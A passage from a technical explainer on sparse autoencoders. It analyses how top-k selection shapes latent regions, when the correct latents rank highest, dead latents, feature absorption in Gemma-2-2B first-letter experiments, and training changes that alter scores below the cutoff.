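Rivals can also change the shape of a latent's region. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single input number x, three latents and k = 2:

z₁ = 1, z₂ = x + 2, z₃ = −x + 2

| x | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Latents that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Latent 1 fires at x = −2 and x = 2 but not at x = 0. Both competing latents score above 1 when x is between −1 and 1, which leaves a gap in the region where latent 1 fires. Its own score never changes, so the competing latents alone determine where it fires. With k = 1 it would never fire, and with k = 3 it would fire everywhere.

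No ReLU latent can have such a region. A half-space is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), and so is any intersection of half-spaces. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to derive exact conditions for separating a concept from everything else in a finite sample. The conditions depend on convex hulls, where the convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it. One ReLU latent can separate the concept only if the hulls of the concept's inputs and the remaining inputs don't touch. Several ReLU latents together can separate it only if the hull of the concept's inputs contains none of the remaining inputs.

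Suppose a concept applies at −2 and 2 but not at 0. The convex hull of its inputs runs from −2 to 2 and includes 0, so no unit of ReLU latents can pick out the concept, however many latents the unit uses. Latent 1 in the top-k example can pick it out alone, so the convexity conditions don't limit top-k latents.

### The shape of top-k regions

The gap example has two pieces, and larger SAEs follow the same pattern. If we fix which rivals outrank a latent, the inputs that satisfy this description form a convex piece, because each comparison between two scores has a flat boundary. The latent's full region is the union of these pieces over every possible set of at most k − 1 outranking rivals, restricted to inputs where its score is positive. For latents i and j, the boundary is where

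(wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0

Its orientation depends on the difference between two encoder rows. An analyst who inspects only latent i's row therefore sees the boundary of P but not the other boundaries of Q.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, count these boundaries. For a given set of k latents out of n to fire, each must outscore each of the n − k others, which makes k(n − k) comparisons. For 32,768 latents and k = 50, that is about 1.6 million. They analyse a top-k encoder without per-latent biases, in which all the boundaries pass through the constant offset b_pre. The region where a given set fires is then an unbounded pyramid with its corner at b_pre. Moving an input twice as far from b_pre in the same direction doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the selection depends only on direction. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that top-k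 suits concepts that differ in angle, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate. With per-latent biases, which many top-k SAEs have, the selection no longer depends only on direction.

With biases included, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, describe the geometry exactly. They treat each encoder row as a point in activation space and give it a weight αᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² + 2bᵢ. Expanding the squared distance from the input to that point gives

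‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2zᵢ(x)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the latent with the smallest weighted distance has the highest score. Top-k thus selects the k nearest points, after an adjustment that favours latents with long rows or large biases. The resulting map of regions is a power diagram. Budd and colleagues prove that top-k SAEs produce exactly the power diagrams in which each cell belongs to a set of k points.

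In the gap example, latent 1's point lies at 0, in the middle of the gap. Latent 1 still doesn't fire on the input x = 0, because its weight is 2 and the competing latents' weights are 5. An input can therefore be close to a latent's encoder row without the latent being selected.

At these boundaries, a top-k latent's output can also jump from zero to the cutoff, whereas a ReLU latent's output rises gradually from zero as the input enters its region. For example, latent 1's output jumps from 0 to 1 when x moves out of the gap. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore have different active latents.

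### When the right latents must rank highest

Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which top-k keeps every latent whose concept is present. They assume that the input is an exact combination of k unit-length dictionary directions, with positive strengths from s₁ (the largest) down to sₖ (the smallest), and that each encoder row equals its decoder column. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions.

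A latent whose concept is present scores its own strength plus leakage from the others. In the worst case all the leakage is negative, and the score is still at least sₖ − kμs₁. A latent whose concept is absent scores at most kμs₁. The present latents therefore rank above all the absent ones if

kμ ≤ sₖ / (2s₁)

With k = 50 and equal strengths, the condition requires the largest overlap to be no more than 0.01. A dictionary of 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions can't meet this requirement, because its largest overlap must be at least 0.021 by the Welch bound, a standard result in geometry. Unequal strengths make the condition stricter.

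So the theorem doesn't guarantee that SAEs of this size select the right latents, but it doesn't show that they often select the wrong ones either. It covers the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and all the leakage pushes in the harmful direction. In practice, much of the leakage may cancel. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an SAE can select the right latents without meeting it. Makhzani and Frey are therefore wrong to infer that a converged SAE's dictionary must have small enough overlaps because the SAE finds the right latents. The theorem also assumes that exactly k concepts are present, so it doesn't cover inputs with more than k.

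### Latents that are outranked everywhere

At the extreme, I covers all of P and the latent never fires. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate how often this happens before training starts, when the encoder rows are random and the biases are zero. They split each score into a fixed part and a varying part:

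zᵢ = wᵢ · m + wᵢ · (x − m)

Here m is the average activation vector. The first term is the same on every input. If it is much larger than the second, the same few latents rank highest whatever the input contains. Simon and colleagues measure this imbalance as γ, the length of m divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They then derive two approximate shares for an SAE with n latents:

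share whose score is never positive = Φ(−c/γ)

share that never enters the top k = Φ(t − c/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

The function Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, and c is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. With k = 64, n = 8,192 and γ = 5, the formulas give 20% for the share of latents that never have a positive score and 94% for the share that never fire. About three quarters of the latents would therefore have a positive score on some input but never fire. As γ grows, the two shares approach 50% and 99.2%, and in the limit only the 64 latents best aligned with the average fire.

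Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first share at initialization and 0.89 with the second. Subtracting the average vector from the activations cut the share of dead latents at initialization from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. This supports the explanation and means that a latent can be outranked on every input for reasons unrelated to any concept. The problem is less pressing for language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, whereas for many protein and vision models most latents stayed dead even in the best configuration.

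### How trained SAEs compare with the theory

Training may not find every region that the geometry allows. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with six clusters of points in two dimensions, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately near to and far from the centre. A flat boundary can isolate a far cluster but not a near one. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on the far cluster the study examined and stayed below about 0.5 on the near one. Top-k latents did only moderately well on both, although the best one captured the far cluster well. Suitable top-k regions should exist for all six clusters because they lie at different angles. The shortfall therefore probably comes from what the SAEs learned or from the values of k, which were never below 4.

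A second test examined the fixed budget of latents, using data with five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Top-k SAEs used the same number of latents for each cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded its dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions. If a concept needs more directions than k allows, a top-k SAE will lose some of the concept's variance however well it ranks the latents.

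Zhang and colleagues ran a similar two-dimensional experiment with eight separate clusters. They ranked the latents by their individual F1 for a concept, combined the best ones into units of increasing size, and recorded which size did best. For a cluster at the edge, a single latent reached an F1 of 1. A cluster surrounded by others was harder:

| SAE | Average active latents | F1 of the best single latent | F1 of the best unit | Latents in that unit |
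|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Top-k | 7 | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |

The best single top-k latent was hardly better than the best single ReLU latent. Top-k did better mainly in combinations of latents, with three top-k latents outperforming seven ReLU latents. These results come from the best of ten training runs with different random seeds, and the seed substantially affected the F1 of single latents.

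On real data the advantage of single top-k latents was much clearer. Zhang and colleagues used 15 concepts: the ten classes of Imagenette, a small collection of labelled photographs, and the five possible star ratings of sentences from Yelp reviews. They trained the SAEs on embeddings, the vectors that a separate model computes for each image or sentence. In the ReLU SAEs, several latents together gave the best F1 for 13 of the 15 concepts. Across both kinds of SAE, a single top-k latent gave the best F1 for 12 of the 15. For tench, a species of fish, one top-k latent reached 0.98, while the best ReLU result was 0.87.

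Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, since a single top-k latent can use boundaries that competing latents create. But top-k training may also have done better on Imagenette because it found better encoder rows. A linear classifier trained on the labels reached an F1 of about 0.998 on its own training data, so a single flat boundary is nearly enough for these classes, and tench was the easiest to separate this way. The ReLU latents therefore fell short because training hadn't found the right half-spaces. The search also covered somewhat more top-k SAEs than ReLU SAEs, 77 against 63 on Imagenette and 78 against 63 on Yelp, which gave top-k more chances to produce the best score.

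We can't use the error identity to decide between these explanations from such a comparison, because the identity holds the scores fixed, and a separately trained ReLU SAE has different encoder rows and biases. P is the region where the top-k SAE's own scores are positive. It can be much broader than any region where a ReLU latent would fire, because training does little to limit a top-k SAE's positive scores below the cutoff.

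Comparing P with Q for the same latent and labelled concept in one trained top-k SAE would isolate the effect of competition. If P already had an F1 near 0.98 for tench, the encoder row would account for the latent's selectivity. If P were broad and only Q matched the class, the selectivity would come from competition with other latents. Zhang and colleagues examine the scores of one trained SAE in this way in their first-letter measurements on Gemma-2-2B, though for inputs on which a general latent fails to fire.

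## What the scores show when a general latent stays silent

In the first-letter task that Zhang and colleagues studied, a latent for "starts with s" misses its concept if it outputs zero on the token "stasis". When a more specific latent fired instead in the top-k SAEs, other latents had usually outscored the general one, by a wide margin except at the smallest k.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described the kind of miss the study examines. In an SAE for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder column has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires with about five times latent 6510's magnitude, so it adds a similar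 amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

The model uses the component of latent 1085 that lies along the probe direction. Chanin and colleagues found that setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared after they removed the probe direction from the latent.

They also showed why training produces this arrangement. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 for a general ("parent") concept and a specific ("child") concept, such as "starts with S" and "short". Every input that contains c also contains p. Consider two latents with these weights:

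parent latent: encoder row p − δc, decoder column p

child latent: encoder row c, decoder column c + δp

δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On the input p + c, the parent latent scores 1 − δ and the child latent scores 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c, which is exact for every δ. But the sum of the outputs falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises, so a penalty on that sum pushes training towards δ = 1. At δ = 1, the parent latent scores exactly zero on p + c, so its gate is closed.

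A top-k SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its k slots for other content. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on 12 artificial features and found the absorption pattern in its weights.

With top-k selection, absorption only requires the parent latent's score to fall below the cutoff, not to zero. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6, the child latent's decoder column is c + p, and the parent latent's encoder row is p − 0.5c. The parent latent scores 0.5, so the selection removes it, and the reconstruction is still exact. In theory, an absorbed parent latent in a top-k SAE can therefore have either a closed gate or a positive score, and only measurement can show which is more common.

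### The first-letter study

Zhang and colleagues measured this in 36 SAEs from the *SAEBench* collection (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Half are ReLU SAEs and half are top-k SAEs. Each half covers dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents at six levels of sparsity, with k ranging from 20 to 640 in the top-k SAEs. All encode the activation vector after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

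The inputs were the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. Two lines of examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", preceded each token. Zhang and colleagues chose latents on 80% of the tokens and measured them on the other 20%.

They identified the parent latents of each letter with a probe. The first parent is the latent whose encoder row aligns best with the probe's direction. They then added up to ten more from the 20 best-aligned latents, each only if it raised the group's F1 by more than 0.03. The group counts as firing when any member fires. Adding latents allows for SAEs that split a letter, for example into one latent for upper-case L and another for lower-case l. Any other latent is a child if at least half of the training tokens that activate it start with the letter.

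A test token counts as absorbed if the probe identifies its letter, no parent latent fires, and another active latent supplies the letter's direction. That latent's decoder column must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe direction, and the latent must supply at least 40% of the activation vector's component along that direction.

This test is easier to run than Chanin and colleagues' original one, which also required the absorbing latent to have a dominant effect on the model's answer. It shows which latent supplies the letter's direction in the reconstruction, but not whether the model uses that direction. The rates aren't comparable with the absorption scores that Karvonen and colleagues published, because the settings for those scores impose no minimum contribution and give credit for partial absorption.

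Zhang and colleagues report detailed figures for five of the SAEs:

| SAE | Letter's tokens on which only a child fires | Absorbed tokens, all letters pooled | Parent fires when a child fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 4k latents, k = 40 | 2% | 4% | 65% |
| Top-k, 65k latents, k = 40 | 35% | 41% | 41% |
| Top-k, 65k latents, k = 160 | 4% | 3% | 91% |
| Top-k, 65k latents, k = 640 | 0% | 0% | 99% |
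| ReLU, 65k latents, L0 = 187 | 3% | 12% | 65% |

When every letter is weighted equally, the absorption rate is 22–32% in the largest top-k SAEs at k = 20 and k = 40, and at most 2.4% in every top-k SAE with k of 160 or more. Each row of the table is a separately trained SAE, so the drop between k = 40 and k = 160 doesn't show the effect of raising k in an SAE that has already been trained.

No ReLU SAE exceeds 7.8% on the same measure, but a low score doesn't show that the sparsest ones are good. When L0 is below about 50, the parent latents fire on only 9–70% of the letter's tokens, and no other latent supplies the missing direction. These SAEs have no latent for the letter that a more specific latent could absorb.

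### The sign and rank of the parent's score

Zhang and colleagues then examined the parent's score on tokens where a child fires and the parent doesn't. At k = 20, the score was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent.

However, positive scores are common in these SAEs. Even if only 2% of a dictionary of 65,536 latents have positive scores, that is about 1,300 latents for 20 slots. A random latent is also a lenient comparison, since most latents fire on far fewer tokens than a letter's parent does. A stricter control would be the same parent's scores on tokens that start with other letters.

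Zhang and colleagues report that the parent falls far below the cutoff except at k = 20. At k of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, which they describe as the top 1–4% of all latents. Those percentages fit only the larger dictionaries, since rank 500 among 4,096 latents would be in the top 12%.

Given these ranks, the parent must be silent mainly because training has shaped the encoder to give it a low score on these tokens. The child cannot simply be taking the parent's slot. If we delete the child, a parent at rank 500 moves up to rank 499 and still outputs zero, because hundreds of other latents remain between it and the cutoff.

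Zhang and colleagues found that parent and child encoder rows are nearly perpendicular, which is compatible with this explanation if many latents absorb the parent. The rows in the toy model are far from perpendicular because it has only one child. At δ = 1, the parent's row is p − c, which has a cosine of −0.71 with the child's row. With 79 perpendicular children, the parent's row would be p minus all 79 child directions, and its cosine with each child's row would be −1/√80, or about −0.11. The largest top-k SAE at k = 40 has about 79 absorbing latents for each letter.

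Comparing ranks across values of k requires caution. A parent that has a positive score but doesn't fire at k = 640 must rank 641st or lower, so part of the increase in rank comes from the larger k alone. The misses also occur on different sets of tokens. In the largest SAEs, a child fires without its parent on 35% of a letter's tokens at k = 40 but on 4% at k = 160. The few misses that remain at larger k may be on the tokens that support the parent least.

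### The same misses in ReLU SAEs

In the ReLU SAEs, a silent parent always has a closed gate, but its score on these tokens still ranked in the top 0.3–3% of all latents, about as high as in the top-k SAEs. The two types of SAE thus differ mainly in where zero falls in the ranking.

Training can explain the difference, since only ReLU SAE training penalizes every positive score. The parent's positive score is therefore partly a product of top-k training, so it isn't strong evidence that the encoder has detected the letter. The parent's high rank, which appears in both types of SAE, is better evidence that it has some support.

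A score's distance below zero could add information about the ReLU parents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) use this distance to study latents that fire on a noun such as "shovel" but stop firing on the same noun in "yellow shovel". They interpret a score near zero as weak alignment and a strongly negative score as suppression. Zhang and colleagues give the ReLU parents' ranks but not their distances from zero, so readers can't use their figures to distinguish weak alignment from suppression.

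### What a narrow miss looks like

Latents can also stop firing with scores just below the cutoff. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased sentences and recorded which latents stopped firing. They averaged the activation vectors of each sentence's tokens and encoded the average, so each score applies to a whole sentence.

In 49 examined cases from a GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 128, a rarely active latent dropped out after a paraphrase. The median rank of these latents after the paraphrase was 158. In one case, a latent at rank 128 was only 0.022 above the cutoff and fell to rank 155. Raising k to 158 would let about half of these latents fire, as long as their scores are positive. For the first-letter parents, k would have to rise to at least 500 to do the same.

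This contrast may come from the choice of test cases rather than from GPT-2's latents being generally closer to the cutoff. Huang and colleagues started with latents that fired on the original sentence, and a paraphrase changes the activation vector only slightly. A first-letter parent may never have come close to firing on the token it misses.

Huang and colleagues also found that the k-th highest score is often negative when k is large, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the selected scores were almost always positive at reasonable values of k. When the cutoff is negative, every latent below it also has a negative score, so its gate is closed and its rank is too low. Zhang and colleagues say the gate is usually open in top-k SAEs, but their percentages are for k = 20, where far more than 20 latents have positive scores, so an analyst working with k = 640 should check the sign directly.

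### Tokens that start with "st"

The largest example of absorption that Zhang and colleagues describe comes from the top-k SAE with about 4,000 latents and k = 40. The parent for s, latent 3477, fires on 77% of the test tokens that start with s, and 76% of the tokens on which it fires start with s. It misses 682 tokens, of which 486 count as absorbed. Latent 2108 alone absorbs 306 of those 486, including "stal", "stasis" and "STOR".

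Latent 2108 responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token. It fires on 4,379 tokens, only 56% of which start with s. The others include "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController". A token such as "stasis" starts with s and contains "st", but only latent 2108 fires on it, not the latent for tokens that start with s.

This differs from "short", where the specific concept lies entirely within the general one. Zhang and colleagues argue that absorption usually involves two overlapping concepts, neither of which contains the other. They found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs, and none had at least 70% of the tokens it fired on within its parent's region.

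That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because absorption removes tokens from the parent's region. If a latent for "short" absorbed the letter on every token that activates it, the latent would lie outside the parent's region even though all its tokens start with s. The stronger evidence is that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens don't start with the letter. Many of these latents respond to a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause".

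Latent 2108 also absorbs an unusually large number of tokens. The figures for latent 3477 imply that about 3,000 test tokens start with s, so this SAE absorbs about 16% of them, compared with 4% of tokens across all letters. In general, each absorbing latent accounts for only about 1% of the tokens that the parent misses. In the largest top-k SAE at k = 40, half of a letter's absorbed tokens are spread over 26 latents.

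Zhang and colleagues report that the parent's output is zero on the "st" tokens, but they don't report its score. The general pattern in top-k SAEs suggests that other latents outranked latent 3477 on most of these tokens, but we can't tell whether they did on "stasis".

Subtracting latent 2108's contribution and scoring the parent again probably wouldn't answer the question either. On the eight example tokens that Zhang and colleagues list, latent 2108 contributes 1.14 to 2.05 times as much of the letter's direction as the activation vector contains. Subtracting that contribution would leave a negative amount of the direction, so a parent aligned with the probe would tend to score low even though the token starts with s.

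### Misses that no other latent makes up for

Only 19% of the tokens that a letter's main latent misses count as absorbed. Zhang and colleagues define the main latent here as the one that fires on the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Indonesian verbs are a clear example of the other misses. The latents for b and m miss the many verbs that start with the prefix ber- or meN-, where N stands for a sound that changes with the following letter.

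Zhang and colleagues counted the verbs that the probe classified correctly but the parent missed. Only 1 of 84 ber- verbs and 6 of 243 meN- verbs were absorbed. This fits the earlier probe results, which indicated that the missed tokens in general were weakly encoded.

The letter can be weakly encoded even though the probe got these verbs right, because the probe only has to favour the correct letter over the others, and a small signal is enough for that. A small signal also makes the absorption test easier to pass, since the 40% threshold is then a smaller amount. Even so, few verbs pass, which suggests that hardly any active latent supplies the letter's direction.

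The parent's scores on the ber- verbs would be a useful check, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them. If weak encoding explains the misses, those scores should be near or below zero. If the input substantially supports the parent but other latents score higher, the parent's scores should be clearly positive, as they usually are where a child fires alone.

The difference also matters when we compare whole SAEs. Across the 36 SAEs, the share of a letter's tokens that the parent misses correlates with the absorption rate at only 0.15. The correlation rises to 0.95 if we count only the misses on which another latent associated with the letter fires, excluding latents within the parent's region. Low recall alone is therefore a poor sign of absorption.

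### Crowded out, or only weakly supported?

A positive score at rank 1,000 may mean that the encoder detected the letter but stronger latents filled the top-k slots, or it may be leakage.

Several results suggest that the encoder detected the letter. The parent scores higher than at least 96% of latents, and its score is positive far more often than a random latent's. The letter is present on the absorbed tokens according to both the label and the probe, so any absorbed token with a positive parent score meets the definition of crowded out.

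But hundreds of latents score higher than the parent without firing, and they can't all represent concepts present in an isolated token. Many of those scores are presumably leakage, so the parent's lower score may be leakage too. The parent also ranks high partly because Zhang and colleagues picked the latent that aligns best with the probe, which we should expect to score fairly well on tokens that the probe recognises.

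The sign and rank figures also don't cover exactly the tokens that pass the absorption test. Zhang and colleagues select tokens for the score measurement by which latents fire, without requiring the probe to be correct. Across the top-k SAEs, the absorption rates from the two ways of counting have a correlation of 0.975, but that compares rates for whole SAEs and doesn't show that the probe would confirm the letter on every token in the score measurement.

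A probe can read the first letter from the activation vector on an absorbed token, so the parent's zero can't be due to missing information. This doesn't show that the parent's score comes from that information, or that the model uses it. Chanin and colleagues' intervention on "short" showed that the model used this information, but only for one token and in a different SAE. The same kind of test would work at layer 12, since they found that the model moves the first letter away from the token only at around layer 18.

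Comparing the parent's scores across different groups of tokens would separate the two explanations more directly. Suppose its average score is 8 on the s tokens where it fires, 1.5 on the s tokens it misses, and 0.2 on similar tokens without an s. The missed tokens would give it some support, though much less than usual. If the missed tokens and the similar tokens both averaged 1.5, the score would be no evidence that the encoder had detected the letter. The similar tokens would have to activate the same child latents, such as "isStatic" for latent 2108, so that both groups produce the same leakage.

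Both explanations can be true. Absorption lets the encoder lower the parent's score on tokens whose letter another latent already supplies. The letter is then present and readable, but training has made the parent's score weak. This fits the measured ranks better than the idea that the parent narrowly misses the cutoff, although the study doesn't test it directly.

Letters are also an unusually simple concept. Every token in the study has exactly one first letter, and each letter applies to thousands of tokens. Many other concepts are rarer, depend on context or have unclear boundaries, and their latents' scores may be closer to the cutoff or further from it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2, but it measures each latent's contribution to the reconstruction, so it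 doesn't show whether a silent parent had a positive score.

The results may also differ in other models. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption and other measures based on labelled concepts behaved quite differently in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because it represents concepts such as spelling less well.

Even within Gemma-2-2B, some differences between SAEs may be due to chance, since the study doesn't compare several training runs of the same SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained closely related SAEs from three random seeds each and found that the seed often changed which one scored best on other SAEBench measures. Chanin left out absorption, so how the seed affects absorption rates and the parents' ranks remains unknown.

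## Experiments that change k, the selection rule or the training loss

Scores below the cutoff are hard to interpret partly because top-k training barely constrains them. Researchers have tried changing k after training, penalising these scores, and replacing the selection rule. Each change's effect on the scores depends on the gradient, the derivatives used to adjust the weights during training.

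### Which scores training adjusts

The reconstruction depends only on the latents that fire. If dᵢ is latent i's decoder column, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the latent's score is

−2 (x − x̂) · dᵢ if the latent fires

0 if the latent is outranked

Makhzani and Frey built this into their training procedure, which sends the error back only through the k largest units.

In the earlier example, the directions of latents a and b have a cosine of 0.5, and the input is x = 10a. Latent a scores 10, and latent b scores 5 even though its concept is absent. With k = 2, both fire, the reconstruction is too large by 5b, and the derivative for b's score is 10, so training lowers that score. With k = 1, only a fires, and the derivative for b's score is zero. The reconstruction would be the same whether b scored 0.5 or 9.9. If b scored above 10, it would replace a, reconstruct the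 input badly and receive a gradient that lowers its score again. Training on this input therefore keeps b below the cutoff but doesn't determine how far below.

Scores below the cutoff aren't arbitrary, though. A latent uses the same encoder row on every input, so the row learned from inputs where it fires also determines its scores on inputs where it doesn't. In larger dictionaries, each latent is trained on fewer inputs. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to fully train an SAE on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. At that rate, ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as many tokens, so with k fixed, the average latent is trained on less than half as many tokens.

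The auxiliary loss for dead latents does use scores that lost the selection. Gao and colleagues define it as follows:

e = x − x̂

ê = W_dec z, using only the highest-scoring dead latents

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

They typically set α to 1/32. The SAE already computes the dead latents' scores from the activation vector x, so the extra loss adds only about 10% to training compute. The loss can give a dead latent a gradient on inputs where top-k selection excluded it.

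The auxiliary term gives no gradient to a live latent just below the cutoff. With the usual window of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires once every 9 million tokens never counts as dead, and it receives no gradient on the tokens in between. Bussmann and colleagues also include an auxiliary term in BatchTopK training. In BatchTopK, whether a live latent's score receives a gradient on a token also depends on the other tokens in the batch.

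The JumpReLU SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* use a different term, which Anthropic developed. For each dead latent, it penalises the gap between the threshold and the score:

ReLU(τᵢ − zᵢ) · ‖dᵢ‖

The term raises a dead latent's score on every input where that score is below the latent's threshold, τᵢ, whatever the input contains. A revived latent may therefore have scores just below its threshold for reasons unrelated to its concept.

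### Raising or lowering k after training

Makhzani and Frey's best classifier for handwritten digits used an SAE trained with k = 25 but kept the 75 largest units at test time. For images of toys, the best classifier used k = 150 in training and kept 300 units at test time. They chose these multiples of k, 3 and 2, on validation data. The units ranked 26th to 75th on the digits therefore carried some useful information. But a classifier can also use leakage. In the example above, latent b's score of 5 is a good sign that a's concept is present, even though b's own concept is absent.

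Reconstruction is a stricter test, because each added latent adds its decoder column scaled by its score. Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents kept in trained top-k SAEs. The reconstruction error kept falling slightly beyond the training value of k and then rose substantially, with a milder effect on the language model's predictions. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k. The result fits the gradient argument, since training never adjusted the size of the additional outputs.

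Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction loss at a larger k:

loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

With Multi-TopK and k = 32, the latents ranked 33rd to 128th also receive a gradient, at one eighth of the weight. This stopped the error from rising at any number of active latents, although reconstruction at k became slightly worse. It also made a fixed threshold a closer substitute for top-k selection. The two did almost equally well throughout, whereas in ordinary top-k SAEs a threshold did as well only when it let through fewer latents than in training.

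Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, went further and trained one SAE on every k up to a maximum K. If x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j highest-scoring latents, the loss is

(1/K) Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖², for j from 1 to K

The latent at rank r appears in every reconstruction from x̂ᵣ onwards. With K = 128, the top latent contributes to all 128 terms and the latent at rank 128 to only one. At j = r, the error is smallest when the latent at rank r outputs exactly the residual left by the higher-ranked latents, which is also what it would output under matching pursuit. Latents below rank K still receive no gradient.

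This SAE and its competitors had 65,536 latents each and were trained on a billion tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. The single SAE matched or beat top-k and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at k = 32, 64 and 128. Computing the loss at only every eighth value of j worked equally well. Above 128 active latents, BatchTopK had an advantage because its reconstructions kept improving up to about 512. This is probably because the number of active latents per token already varies during BatchTopK training.

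Balagansky and colleagues reduced k from 128 to 32 in trained top-k and BatchTopK SAEs, then counted the latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. These SAEs had many more such latents than the SAE trained on every k. Evidently, some latents had fired mostly when they ranked near the bottom of the top 128.

In their results, a fixed threshold lowered the share of variance explained from 0.858 to 0.851 for a top-k SAE trained at k = 64 and raised it by about 0.001 for BatchTopK. Even when reconstruction changes this little, the inputs that activate a particular latent may change.

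### Penalising the scores below the cutoff

Multi-TopK and the loss over every k train some lower-ranked latents to contribute to the reconstruction. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, instead push the scores below the cutoff towards zero. On each input, their penalty adds up the positive scores of outranked latents:

R = Σ max(zᵢ, 0), over the latents i that don't fire on this input but fire on at least one input in the batch

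The training loss adds λR, an ℓ1 penalty averaged over the batch, to the reconstruction and auxiliary losses. Older ReLU SAEs use a similar penalty, but R excludes the selected latents, so it does not shrink the outputs that reconstruct the input. When Jacquier and colleagues penalised the selected latents as well, reconstruction worsened much faster as λ increased.

Restricting the penalty to latents that fire somewhere in the batch is just as important. A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss to offset the penalty, so its scores would keep falling. Without the restriction, the number of dead latents for one model rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192. This comparison used a single random seed, but the number of dead latents increased in nearly every configuration.

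The main experiments used image embeddings from three vision models: CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the image collections ImageNet and Open Images at k = 32, 64 and 128, with three seeds for each setting. They introduced the penalty after 10 of the 50 passes through the data.

They measured how consistent each latent was in two ways. Monosemanticity is the average similarity between the embeddings of images that activate the latent, with more weight on strong activations. Class purity is the share of activating images that belong to the latent's most common class. These are the results on ImageNet at k = 32, where R² is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

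| Model | R², without → with penalty | Monosemanticity | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.775 → 0.774 | 0.498 → 0.526 | 0.220 → 0.278 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.774 → 0.774 | 0.586 → 0.594 | 0.285 → 0.310 |
| ViT | 0.776 → 0.780 | 0.346 → 0.474 | 0.244 → 0.384 |

Monosemanticity rose in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k, and R² never fell by more than 0.001. The gains for the ViT were far larger than the variation between seeds. Jacquier and colleagues chose λ to maximise monosemanticity on validation images, which could slightly inflate the monosemanticity results, but they did not use class labels to choose it.

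Purity also depends on how often latents fire. ImageNet has 50 validation images for each of 1,000 classes. With k = 32, the average latent fires on about 195 of the 50,000 images, and a latent that fires on that many can have a purity of at most 0.26. At k = 128, the corresponding limit is 0.06. An average purity above these limits requires some latents to fire much less often than others. We therefore can't attribute the fall in purity at larger k to worse latents alone, and the penalty may have raised purity partly by changing how evenly the latents fire. Purity also measures only precision, so it doesn't show whether a latent became purer by missing more images of its own class.

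For CLIP at k = 64, Jacquier and colleagues sorted the positive scores on each image and averaged the scores at each rank across images. The penalty left the top 64 almost unchanged and reduced those below the cutoff. It also stopped the reconstruction error from rising when they kept more than k latents. This doesn't show that the additional latents had become accurate, since outputs close to zero add little error even when they are wrong.

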